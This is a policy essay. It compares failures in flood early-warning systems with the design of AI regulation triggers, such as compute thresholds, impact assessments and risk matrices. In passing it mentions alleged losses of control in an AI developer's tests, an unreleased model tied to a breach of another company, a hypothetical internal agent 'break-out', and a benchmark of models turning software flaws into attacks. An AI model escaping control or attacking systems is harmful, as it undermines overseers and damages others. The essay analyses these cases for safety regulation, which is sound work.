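Floods in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021, the region of Valencia in October 2024 and the Texas Hill Country in July 2025 killed about 500 people in total, even though forecasters had already warned of dangerous rain in each place. Before a warning gets people to safety, someone has to work out where the water will go, pass the message on, and decide to close a road or evacuate a building. These tasks often fall to different bodies. In Europe, weather agencies issue weather warnings, but local governments mostly have to alert residents. An expert quoted by the news site Context thinks this split may have hampered communication in Valencia. She also blames divided responsibilities and limits on data sharing for the failure of early warning in the 2021 floods.

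### The Ahr valley, July 2021

Germany's weather service began warning of the storm on 11 July, three days before the flood in the Ahr valley. *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley* (Rhein and Kreibich, 2025) reports that a forecast from 24 hours ahead put the Ahr's peak at 5.74 metres at the Altenahr gauge. That was two metres higher than the peak of the last significant flood, in 2016, in which nobody died. The river reached about 10.2 metres.

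*Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the official messages. The district of Ahrweiler sent a first flood warning between 14:00 and 15:00 on 14 July through a phone app that about 18% of residents subscribed to. At 19:35 the app warned of a river level above 5 metres. A flood of about 3.7 metres was expected only once a century. The attached advice was to avoid cellars and flooded streets and to clear the drains. By 20:30, houses in Altenahr were half under water. At 23:09 the district declared an emergency and told everyone within 50 metres of the river to leave, which was itself dangerous by then. Helicopters later lifted more than 330 people from roofs and trees, and 134 people died in the valley.

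The warnings failed partly because nobody foresaw the impact. Hydrologists had based the official map of an extreme flood on river records that began in 1947, so it took no account of a flood in 1804 with a similar flow. Rhein and Kreibich went through the public prosecutor's file on each death and found that 75% of the deaths they could place on the map were outside its danger zones, where the map had given people reason to feel safe.

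The decision to evacuate also came late. The forecast of 5.74 metres was far too low, but even a flood of that height would have been worse than anything most residents had seen, so an official could have ordered an evacuation without knowing that the water would reach 10 metres. In most German states this decision belongs to the district administrator, an elected politician who needs no training in disaster management and whose district usually has to bear the costs. This arrangement gives an administrator a reason to wait, though Thieken and colleagues leave open whether it is a main weakness of the system.

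They also surveyed 1,315 people in the two worst-hit states. In Rhineland-Palatinate, which includes the Ahr, 29% had received no warning. Of the people warned in either state, 85% hadn't expected very severe flooding. But the survey ran online, and only two respondents from Rhineland-Palatinate were over 80. About four-fifths of those who died in the Ahr valley were 60 or older, so the survey gives little idea of what the people most at risk knew.

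### Valencia, October 2024

Spain's weather agency, AEMET, told the authorities and the public two days ahead that there was a 70% chance of torrential rain, according to Euronews (2024). At about 7:30 a.m. on 29 October, it issued a red alert, its highest level. This was a standard warning, since AEMET sets its alert colours by fixed amounts of rain. The regional government had to turn it into instructions for residents.

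By 10:30, emergency crews were rescuing people from vehicles. An hour later the Poyo ravine overflowed at Chiva, upstream of Valencia's southern suburbs, and around noon the University of Valencia stopped all activity, according to Orain's (2025) chronology of the day. The regional government opened its emergency coordination centre at 17:00. By 18:43 the Poyo was carrying 1,686 cubic metres of water a second, according to Barcelona Metropolitan.

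The head of the region's emergency call service told the court that at 18:35 officials were considering an alert to every phone, but the government did not send it until 20:11 (Ara, *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered*, 2025). During those 96 minutes, water was pouring into streets, houses and garages. Safe Communities Portugal cites reports that most of the victims disappeared between 19:00 and 20:00, before the alert went out.

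Zurich Insurance's *PERC Report on Valencia Floods* (2025) counts 229 deaths in the region and describes how runoff raced down the ravines towards the coast and suddenly flooded densely built suburbs. Residents who looked out at a dry street had no reason to connect a rain alert with a flood coming from the hills, so someone else had to make that connection and warn them. But the mayor of Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, told the investigating judge that the emergency service never called her and that the phone alert arrived while rescues were under way, as Marco (2026) reports in *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana*.

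The judge has said that the deaths could have been avoided, though the property damage could not, and she called the alert "notably late" (The Olive Press, 2025). She also criticised its content because she considers staying indoors the wrong instruction for people on ground floors and in garages (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). In October 2026 she singled out two former regional officials, writing that deaths could have been avoided "if they had exercised their functions" (Spanish original in El Plural, 2026, *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*). She has declined to open speculative investigations of mayors, who in her view had no legal duty to protect residents in this emergency (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*). Her investigation is still open, and these are not verdicts.

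The delay in deciding to alert the public caused most of the harm here. The red alert had been in force for more than twelve hours when the region alerted the public by phone. Other bodies found the red alert sufficient to act on during that time. The university closed, and Zurich Insurance found that several municipalities had activated their emergency protocols early because of the official alerts.

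### The Texas Hill Country, July 2025

The warning in Texas came closest to being impact-based. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July, the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for part of Kerr County with the damage label "considerable". More than 130 people died in the region's floods, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), including 25 girls, two counselors and the director at Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the Guadalupe River.

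FOX 4's *New report details key failings by Camp Mystic during deadly 2025 floods* quotes an investigator who told state lawmakers that the camp had been on notice of possible flash floods since the previous evening and was responsible for 557 girls. A spokesman for the owners said soon after the flood that the director had seen the 1:14 warning and started moving girls at about 2:30. Staff then went from cabin to cabin in several trips. Many of the girls who died were in Bubble Inn, one of the cabins staff reached on the third set of trips.

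The Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concludes that the camp had no written emergency plans that met state requirements and did not evacuate in time "despite ample opportunity to do so". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that an investigator told lawmakers the counselors acted heroically but had no evacuation plan to follow. The warning reached the person who had to act, but he had to improvise a response at night.

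Elsewhere in Kerr County, warnings often didn't reach people. The county had no flood sirens. When a volunteer firefighter asked dispatchers at 4:22 a.m. to send a local phone alert, one replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Everyone survived downstream in Comfort, which had sirens, according to iNFOnews' *A small Texas community where everyone survived flooding has sirens*. But the water reached Comfort hours later, after the disaster upstream had already happened, so this isn't a fair test of sirens.

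| | Ahr valley | Valencia | Texas Hill Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | River above 5 metres, 19:35 | Red alert for rain, about 7:30 | Flash flood, "considerable" damage, 1:14 |
| Who had to act | District administrator | Regional government | Camp director, county officials |
| When they acted | Evacuation order at 23:09 | Phone alert at 20:11 | Camp began moving girls at about 2:30, by its owners' account |
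| Deaths | 134 | 229 | More than 130 |
| Main break | Impact not foreseen, decision late | Decision late | No plan at the camp, message not passed on in the county |

Better descriptions of the expected damage could have helped most in the Ahr valley, where officials and residents imagined a much smaller flood. They would have helped less in Valencia, unless they had made officials act faster. At Camp Mystic, the director would still have had no plan, even with a more vivid warning.

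### What a few disasters can prove

Storm Éowyn, in January 2025, went very differently. The Irish weather service put the whole country under a red wind warning, and the Met Office issued red warnings for Northern Ireland and part of Scotland. The British government sent an alert to about 4.5 million phones the evening before the storm. Schools closed across the island of Ireland, buses and trains stopped, and most people stayed at home. Gusts on Ireland's west coast passed 180 kilometres an hour, a national record, and about 768,000 Irish homes and businesses lost power. Two young men died after trees fell on their cars.

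Nobody knows how many people would have died without the red warnings, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the low death toll. Staying at home was also easy because officials had closed most of the places people might have gone, and home offers good shelter from a gale. In the Ahr valley and Valencia floods, by contrast, many people died because they were at home on the ground floor.

Looking only at disasters can also mislead. Governments rarely hold inquiries into storms that kill nobody, so we seldom learn how often officials react late without a disaster following. Suppose officials react late in 15 out of 20 dangerous storms, and 3 of the 20 become disasters. Even if lateness makes no difference, the chance that all three disasters fall among the 15 late cases is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or about 40%. Three inquiries could easily all blame delay even if it caused none of the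 disasters.

To rule this out, researchers need comparison cases. Rhein and Kreibich suggest comparing equally dangerous places in the Ahr valley with and without deaths, but they didn't attempt this themselves. German prosecutors faced the same difficulty, and in 2024 they closed their case against the former district administrator because they couldn't prove to the criminal standard that an earlier evacuation order would have saved lives.

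An alert sent at 20:11 can't have saved anyone who drowned at 19:30, and this proves that some warnings came too late to work. We can't tell from the timelines whether earlier warnings would have worked.

The Texas Hill Country flooded again in July 2026, which allows a rough comparison with 2025. By then the state had required more sirens and stricter safety rules for camps, and had spent $50 million on warning systems and other infrastructure, according to Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country*. Forecasters briefed local officials days ahead. Officials confirmed two deaths. *Floodwaters reached higher ground in Kerrville this year* (Phillips, 2026) reports that one creek in the town rose at least four feet higher than the year before. The governor called the flooding in Kerrville worse than in 2025, noted that nobody had died there, and credited the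 sirens and text alerts, according to The Center Square.

He may be partly right. But a National Weather Service hydrologist told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Guadalupe "all came down at once" in 2025, whereas in 2026 the water came in stages, which gave people longer to get away. People also remembered the 2025 flood. In the German survey, people rated their knowledge of how to protect themselves on a six-point scale. Those who had been through one earlier flood rated it about half a point higher than those who had been through none, and those who had been through three rated it about one and a half points higher. The low death toll in 2026 is encouraging for the whole set of changes, but we can't tell from it how much the sirens contributed.

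Those changes did not include training. ABC13 Houston's *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* (2026) reports that the state's emergency management chief has repeatedly asked lawmakers to require minimum training for local emergency coordinators, but the bill failed. As in Germany, the person who has to make the decision in the middle of the night may never have practised it.

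### Letting the damage label send the alert

One remedy is to take some decisions before the emergency. American phone alerts already work this way. The National Weather Service sends its most urgent warnings to every compatible phone in the area, unless the owner has switched the alerts off. The type of warning and its damage label determine which ones go out:

| Warning | Sent to phones |
|---|---|
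| Tornado | Always |
| Flash flood | Only with the label "considerable" or "catastrophic" |
| Thunderstorm | Only with the label "destructive" |

The service used to send every flash flood warning to phones. It now sends only some of them, because people were getting too many alerts, and someone who turns alerts off after a minor flood won't get the warning about a deadly one.

The forecaster still has to judge how bad the flood will be to choose a label. After that, nobody has to decide whether the danger justifies alerting the public. Valencia's officials spent more than an hour and a half deciding this, and Kerr County's dispatcher had to refer the decision to a supervisor. The Weather Service's alert for Kerr County needed no approval of this kind because its 1:14 warning carried the label "considerable".

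However, the rule only triggers a message. That message can't wake someone whose phone is off or out of range, and the girls at Camp Mystic weren't allowed phones. The rule also doesn't specify which cabin a camp director should empty first.

### Letting a forecast release money

Aid agencies have extended the idea from messages to action. Red Cross societies and United Nations agencies use forecast-based financing in many countries. Under this system, a forecast triggers funding for steps that planners have already chosen.

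The planners begin with records of past damage. Suppose the five highest floods on a river in 30 years peaked at 19.6, 19.8, 20.1, 20.4 and 20.6 metres. The two lowest each destroyed fewer than 200 houses, and the other three each destroyed more than 3,000. The planners would set the danger level at about 20 metres, since losses jump there. They then check how well forecasts have predicted such floods, and choose the forecast probability and lead time that will trigger action. Finally, they write a protocol that sets out who will do what, when and with what money. For example, volunteers might hand out water purification tablets four days before the peak and help families move livestock two days before.

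The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies approves such protocols in advance and keeps a fund for them. When a forecast crosses the agreed level, the fund pays without a new application. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund has similar arrangements with UN agencies.

These schemes combine impact-based and criteria-based triggers. Planners assess impact, including who lives by the river and how easily their houses collapse, months or years ahead, when there is time to collect records and argue about them. When a flood threatens, the duty officer only has to compare a forecast with a threshold the planners set based on damage.

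### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

In 2020 the UN tested such a scheme, with two triggers, on the Jamuna, one of Bangladesh's largest rivers. Preparations, such as checking the lists of recipients, would start if a forecast up to 15 days ahead gave more than a 50% chance of a flow that occurs about once in five years. Aid distribution would start if a five-day forecast showed the river rising 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecasts met the first trigger on 4 July and the second a week later. The UN fund provided $5.2 million for three agencies, and one of them, the World Food Programme, sent 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households.

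*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) used a phone survey about three months after the flood to compare households that had received the money with similar households that had not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood. When surveyed, they were still eating somewhat better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on expensive terms. Most of these effects were modest, as one would expect from a single payment of $53.

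Unlike the three flood inquiries, the study has a comparison group, but the money was not assigned at random. If the households that missed out were already poorer or harder to reach, part of the difference would have existed anyway. The main comparison is also between early cash and no cash, so it shows that the money helped but not how much the early timing helped. To measure that, researchers would have to compare early cash with the same sum sent after the flood. The effect of timing matters to the case for forecast triggers because an ordinary relief payment needs no forecast.

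### When the disaster doesn't come

A scheme that acts on forecasts will sometimes pay out for a flood that doesn't happen, which aid workers call acting in vain. If the scheme is triggered by a 50% chance of flooding, up to half of its payouts could be in vain even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the money buys. Suppose an agency releases $1.2 million, made up of $1 million in cash for poor families and $200,000 for delivery. Acting before a flood prevents $800,000 more in losses than waiting does. If the flood doesn't come, the families still have the $1 million, so only the $200,000 is wasted. By the cost–loss rule from the discussion of weather warnings, the agency should act when the chance of a flood is above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. If it spent the $1.2 million on an evacuation instead, a false alarm would waste all of it, and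 the threshold would rise to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8), or 60%.

The first figure slightly overstates the case for cash, because a fund that pays out in June for a flood that never comes may have nothing left for a real one in August. Planners reduce this risk by paying only when a rare flood is forecast, as the UN did, and by splitting the response in two. Cheap preparations start on the early, uncertain forecast, and expensive aid waits for the later one.

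Evacuations are harder to automate, because a false alarm disrupts thousands of lives and benefits nobody. Some German states have automated the step before evacuation, which is declaring a state of emergency. Thieken and colleagues report that in Saxony this happens automatically if flood forecasts exceed the highest warning level, so no administrator has to weigh the costs first. Researchers have yet to establish how well this works or whether other regions could copy it.

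The choice of measurement matters as much as the decision to automate. In Valencia, a rule tied to the red alert for rain would have fired more than eleven hours before 19:00, when most of the victims began to disappear. A rule tied to the Poyo passing its first alert level, which the river authority reported at 12:07, would have given nearly seven hours' warning. A rule tied to the enormous flow recorded at 18:43 would have given 17 minutes. The rain alert comes earliest but is the poorest guide to which streets will flood, so a rule based on it would produce the most false alarms.

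An automatic rule in the Ahr valley could have triggered the emergency response hours before 23:09, since even the low forecast was far above the once-in-a-century level. But an automatic response follows plans made beforehand, and the officials' plans relied on a map whose danger zones were much too small. An order to evacuate those zones would have missed the places where three-quarters of the victims died.

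## What can AI rules take from weather warnings?

An AI regulator could borrow weather services' risk matrix or cost–loss rule, or aid agencies' practice of agreeing on actions before a flood. These all deal with hazards that don't react to the rules, whereas the companies that make AI systems do react, know more about their systems than the regulator, and pay for any safeguards.

### Developers can avoid a threshold

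Unlike a storm, an AI developer can change its behavior to stay below a threshold. A developer that plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can stop at 0.95 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just under California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. This cuts the training compute by about a fifth. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, better methods make up for that in about two and a half months.

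*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to get around a compute threshold, such as distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) and splitting a training run between places that report separately. It adds that none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to verify the figures companies report. Arnold and Bernardo still consider training compute hard to circumvent, and it is harder to manipulate than pretraining loss.

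When companies avoid a rule, they can also make matters worse. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies can also avoid impact-based triggers by changing how they describe a product. A company can't change how ill a hospital's patients are, but it can describe its triage software as a tool that merely prepares material for a nurse, and so claim an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk duties. Developers, unlike storms, can react to a trigger, which is a problem for any trigger that a company can escape without making its product safer.

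A trigger based on use has an advantage over a compute threshold when companies try to avoid the duties. If a company keeps its model out of hospitals, the model's errors can't hurt patients, so the rule still achieves its purpose. A company that gets under a compute threshold by training more efficiently ends up with a model that is just as capable. This is an inference from how the triggers work, and nobody has measured how companies respond. The same reasoning favours joining conditions with "or". A developer can escape most of SB 53 by staying below either its compute threshold or its revenue threshold, but would have to stay below both if either one were enough to trigger the duties.

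### Developers judge their own products

The Met Office has no commercial interest in the storms it assesses, and it doesn't pay for precautions such as closing bridges. But a developer that assesses the impact of its own model has to pay for safeguards if it finds a serious risk, which gives it a reason not to find one.

The scoring method of Taggart and Wilke makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. For a boundary at probability *t*, their penalties of *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss make honesty the best policy. Suppose a company must also pay *k* for safeguards whenever it reports a risk above the boundary, with *k* on the same scale as the penalties. If the true probability of harm is *q*, reporting a high risk then costs (1 − *q*)*t* + *k* on average, and reporting a low one costs *q*(1 − *t*). The company does better by reporting a high risk only when

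*q* > *t* + *k*

With a boundary at 10% and a *k* of 0.2, a self-interested company would admit to the risk only above 30%. A regulator could multiply the penalties by ten, which would reduce the distortion to *k*/10 and the company's boundary to 12%. This extension is an inference from the scoring method, which was designed for forecasters with no such costs. But the company pays the penalty for a miss only if the harm happens. It may expect that the harm never will, and it can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

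This difference is a stronger argument against impact-based triggers than against compute thresholds, because a company can more easily skew an estimate of harm in its own favor than a count of operations. New York City's rule for hiring software shows the risk of letting employers decide whether a law covers them. *Beyond Training* reports a similar criticism of the AI Act, that by relying on "systemic risk" it lets private companies define the risk that triggers their own duties.

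An outside assessor removes some of the bias. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside evaluators today need the developer's permission and work under contracts the developer helps write. This gives evaluators who want access to the next model a reason to judge the current one leniently.

Even independent assessors can disagree. Taggart and Wilke note that two forecasters with identical estimates can issue different warnings if the warning service defines its categories loosely. Under an AI rule, a similar disagreement could decide whether a company launches a product as usual or faces months of extra work. An AI rule that uses a risk matrix would therefore need numerical boundaries, even though the Met Office manages with descriptions.

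### Catastrophes are too rare to learn from

Suppose a weather service forecasts a 10% chance of flooding on 100 occasions when the true chance is 30%. It will see about 30 floods where it expected 10 and will know something is wrong.

Suppose an AI regulator estimates that each of 20 models has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 3%. The probability of a year without any catastrophe is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%, at the estimated rate and 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or 54%, at the true rate. A year without a catastrophe is the most likely result in both cases, so one such year is weak evidence about which rate is correct. Five such years would be better evidence, because their probabilities are 37% and 5%, but by then developers would have replaced most of the 20 models.

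Nobody can check an impact-based trigger or a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP against a record of catastrophes. The problem is less visible with the compute threshold because the regulator never has to write down a probability that might prove wrong.

Smaller harms are common enough to learn from. Bommasani and colleagues recommend incident reporting for AI and cite the American aviation system as an example. In that system, NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents, many of which cause no accident. AI may already supply comparable material. California alleges more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests, and a weather forecaster would consider that a reasonably large sample.

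Bommasani and colleagues would start with a short list of reportable harms and widen it as reports came in, because important cases are hard to find when everything must be reported. They cite an estimate that reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

A regulator could go further and score companies' forecasts. Before a test, for example, a company could state the probability that outsiders will get past a safeguard within a month, and the regulator could apply Taggart and Wilke's penalties to the result. This is an inference from their claim that the method suits other kinds of risk, provided the matrix describes the risk adequately. Poor forecasts of small failures would be a reason to doubt a company's other estimates, though a company that forecast small failures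 well might still misjudge a large one.

### Companies need to know whether a rule covers them

Unlike someone who misreads an amber weather warning, a company that misreads a legal trigger may have to pay a penalty. The company also has to budget for safeguards long before it knows how people will use its model.

Evidence about how people respond to weather warnings matters much less for AI rules, because an obligation doesn't depend on persuading anyone. In the Swiss app experiment, people did no more in response to an impact-based warning than to a standard one, but that isn't an argument against impact-based AI rules. The experiments on false alarms also matter less, because a company can't legally ignore an obligation just because the last one proved unnecessary, although it may lobby against the law.

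However, clarity matters far more for an obligation than for a warning, and training compute makes a clear trigger. Arnold and Bernardo argue that models often differ in training compute by a factor of ten or more, so a company can usually tell which side of a threshold it is on. It can't be as certain in advance how an impact assessment will turn out.

Weather services have partly solved this problem by acting in stages. Taggart and Wilke describe matrices for different lead times, in which the same likelihood and severity might lead to no warning a week ahead, a yellow one three days ahead and an orange one on the day. Forecast-based financing also works in stages, funding cheap preparations on an early forecast and expensive aid on a later one.

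An AI rule could likewise use the compute a developer plans to use as the trigger for light duties, such as notifying the regulator and protecting the model's weights. More demanding safeguards would depend on tests and the intended use, which become known later, but the developer would at least know from the start that an assessment was coming. Applying this to AI is an inference, based on determination time limiting AI rules much as lead time limits weather warnings.

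### Who receives the warning

Weather warnings help people in a storm's path protect themselves, but they can't weaken the storm. Most AI obligations, by contrast, fall on whoever makes or supplies the system.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain that runs from development and diffusion, through use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. Rules for developers usually act on the first two links, while what the paper calls adaptation acts on the rest. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make it harder to find out who works there, train its staff to spot such emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that a thief can't tell which ones are real.

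They expect adaptation to become more important because controlling developers will get harder as training gets cheaper. By one estimate they cite, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

The closest AI equivalent of a public weather warning would therefore go to hospitals, banks or the people who maintain widely used software. Before releasing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a developer could have to tell them what kinds of attack to expect and what to repair first. This warning would be impact-based even if a compute threshold or a test score triggered it. Because a hospital could ignore it, the research on wording and false alarms would apply again.

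### What carries over

Some weather practices survive these differences better than others.

| Weather practice | Use in AI rules | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a boundary by the cost of misses and false alarms | Carries over | Taggart and Wilke, for risks that the matrix describes adequately |
| Studying impact in advance, then watching a simple measure | Carries over for known uses | Inference from forecast-based financing |
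| Cheap action early, expensive action later | Carries over | Inference from lead-time matrices and forecast-based financing |
| Relying on the forecaster's own judgement | Needs an outside check | *Frontier AI Auditing* and New York City's experience |
| Comparing forecasts with what happened | Works for common harms and near misses | Bommasani and colleagues on incident reports; the limit is an inference |
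| Warning the people in danger | Works as an additional duty | Inference from Bernardi and colleagues |

The practices that carry over can be combined in a two-stage rule. The first stage covers any system whose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train or that is used in a sensitive area, such as healthcare. It requires only tests and an impact assessment. In the second stage, the assessors place the system in a risk matrix, which determines whether it needs further safeguards.

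Published work supports parts of this rule. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter, Arnold and Bernardo would follow that filter with capability tests, and *Beyond Training* accepts compute for selecting models to scrutinize but not for governing them after training. The list of sensitive uses resembles the AI Act's. Adding a weather-style matrix to these parts is an inference, and the example below illustrates the reasoning but does not test the rule.

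### Four systems under three rules

All the figures in this example are invented.

| System | Training compute | Users | Harm per year without safeguards | Average harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse writer: a very large model with harmless uses | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 million | Negligible | $0 |
| Flaw finder: a mid-sized model that is good at finding software flaws | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12 million | 2% chance of attacks costing $1 billion | $20 million |
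| Triage model: a small open model used in hospitals | 10<sup>23</sup> | 5,000 nurses | 50% chance of errors costing $20 million | $10 million |
| Internal agent: an unreleased model that a company uses itself | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 300 staff | 5% chance of a break-out costing $400 million | $20 million |

The internal agent resembles the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach.

Safeguards cost $5 million a year for each system and prevent all the harm. By the cost–loss rule, they are worthwhile against a $20 million loss if its probability is above 5/20, or 25%. The boundary is 2.5% for a $200 million loss and 0.5% for a $1 billion loss. These boundaries give the matrix for the second stage. Each column covers harm at that level or worse, as Taggart and Wilke advise, and a system needs safeguards if its probability is above the boundary in any column.

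| Chance per year | At least $20 million | At least $200 million | At least $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 2.5% to 25% | None | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 0.5% to 2.5% | None | None | Safeguards |
| Under 0.5% | None | None | None |

The last column is close to the property-damage figure in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A real law would need several levels of duty. Its drafters would also have to put a value on injured patients, which is a moral choice they couldn't settle with a matrix.

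A compute rule set at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP requires safeguards only for the verse writer, which results in one false alarm and three misses. A rule set at 10 million users covers both the verse writer and the flaw finder, which results in one false alarm and two misses.

All four systems enter the first stage of the two-stage rule, three because of their compute and the triage model because of its use. Anyone can download the triage model, so its developer may not know that hospitals use it, and the duty has to fall on the company that builds it into hospital software. If the assessors get the figures right, the flaw finder has a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, the triage model a 50% chance of a $20 million loss, and the internal agent a 5% chance of losing more than $200 million. These three need safeguards and the verse writer doesn't, so there are no misses or false alarms, although the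 verse writer's developer has gone through an unnecessary assessment.

### What the errors cost

Suppose each assessment costs $1 million. A rule's yearly cost is then the amount companies must spend on safeguards and assessments to comply, plus the average harm from the systems it misses.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Safeguards | Assessments | Average harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
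| No rule | 3 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 3 | 1 | $5 million | $0 | $50 million | $55 million |
| Above 10 million users | 2 | 1 | $10 million | $0 | $30 million | $40 million |
| Two-stage rule | 0 | 0 | $15 million | $4 million | $0 | $19 million |
| Safeguards for all four | 0 | 1 | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $20 million |

The compute rule is worse than having no rule because it requires spending on safeguards for the one system that doesn't need them. That result depends on the choice of systems. If the internal agent had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, the compute rule would have covered it and cost $40 million, the same as the user-count rule.

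The case for the two-stage rule is weaker in the last row, where three out of four systems are harmful. Requiring safeguards for everyone costs only $1 million more and needs no assessors, so there isn't much point in sorting the systems.

In practice, harmless systems are far more common. With ten verse writers instead of one, safeguards for every system would cost $65 million. The two-stage rule would cost $28 million because it clears harmless systems at little cost. The compute rule would cost $100 million and the user-count rule $85 million, both more than the $50 million of harm that would occur with no rule.

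On the same figures, the first threshold can be low enough to let in ten harmless systems for every harmful one and still be worth having. The three harmful systems cause an average of $16.7 million in harm each, so finding one and spending $5 million on safeguards saves $11.7 million. At $1 million per assessment, screening pays as long as more than about one system in twelve is harmful.

### When assessors make mistakes

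So far the assessors have been perfect, which is the assumption that most flatters the two-stage rule. Suppose they wrongly clear each harmful system with probability *m*. The average cost for the original four systems, in millions of dollars, is then

4 + 15(1 − *m*) + 50*m* = 19 + 35*m*

If they wrongly clear 20% of harmful systems, the cost is $26 million. At 60%, the cost is $40 million, the same as under the user-count rule. Above 60%, the user-count rule is cheaper.

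A 60% miss rate would be very poor for a weather service, but it is plausible for a rule that lets companies assess themselves. State auditors found possible violations of New York City's hiring-software law, most of which city officials had missed. The ranking therefore depends on who does the assessment and how well.

The first stage can also miss systems. If the internal agent had taken only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, it would have been below the compute line, and no outside customer would have been using it for anything on the list. The two-stage rule would then have cost $33 million, still less than the other two rules but much more than before. Lawmakers could close this gap by listing internal tests of hacking ability as a sensitive use.

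### Finding enough assessors

A regulator may not have enough staff to do any of this. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. If an assessment takes four people three months (another invented figure) and each model needs a new one every year, these models alone would require 165 full-time assessors. Every hospital, school and employer with a system on the sensitive list would add to the workload.

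*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Among the evaluators, METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had substantially fewer resources. Evaluators often got only days with a model and rarely more than a few weeks, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Their findings also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a system soon after the evaluation ends.

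More staff wouldn't remove the need for judgement. Nobody knows whether the flaw finder's chance of causing a $1 billion loss is 2% or 0.2%, and at 0.2% the matrix would release it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators also use different scoring methods and often don't write down what counts as a pass. A company could reasonably complain that its duties depended on which team evaluated it. Arnold and Bernardo describe a different worry among legislators, that an agency with this much discretion might use a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots.

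Parts of this objection have good answers. Many assessments could be short. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some requirements if, after months of use, it hasn't contributed to the risk in question, or if people have stopped using it. They would also let developers of similar models share paperwork. A verse-writing model that passed its assessment last year and has barely changed shouldn't need four people to spend three months on another.

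Tests can replace some of the guesswork. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 at 120 and GPT-5.4 at 54, while the other combinations of model and software managed fewer than 15 each. A regulator could announce in advance that 100 successes will place a model in the "0.5% to 2.5%" row, just as the river town warns at 3 metres without working out the damage each time. The number would be somewhat arbitrary and would need revising, but a developer could check its model against it before release. Koessler and colleagues also recommend using risk estimates to set capability thresholds.

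Arnold and Bernardo propose limiting the agency's discretion with a clause that states the law's purpose. An update could then extend the law only to, for example, the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. They would also fix the dates of reviews and the evidence the agency must consider, and give companies notice and a chance to comment. The agency would still make judgements, but companies would know when to expect them and on what grounds.

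The government doesn't need to do every assessment itself. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe how, under SB 53, companies design and disclose their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. They argue that California will have to strengthen its evaluation capacity for this to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding private auditors, with an accreditation scheme and a non-profit body to supervise them under standards that the government approves. According to the paper, these auditors could probably cover the industry broadly at the less demanding levels of audit, though not yet at the highest.

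Spot checks deter false claims only if the penalties are large enough. In the example, a company that wrongly declares its system harmless saves $5 million a year. If the regulator re-examines one assessment in five and always detects a false one, the fine has to exceed $25 million to make cheating unprofitable. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough even if the regulator checked every company.

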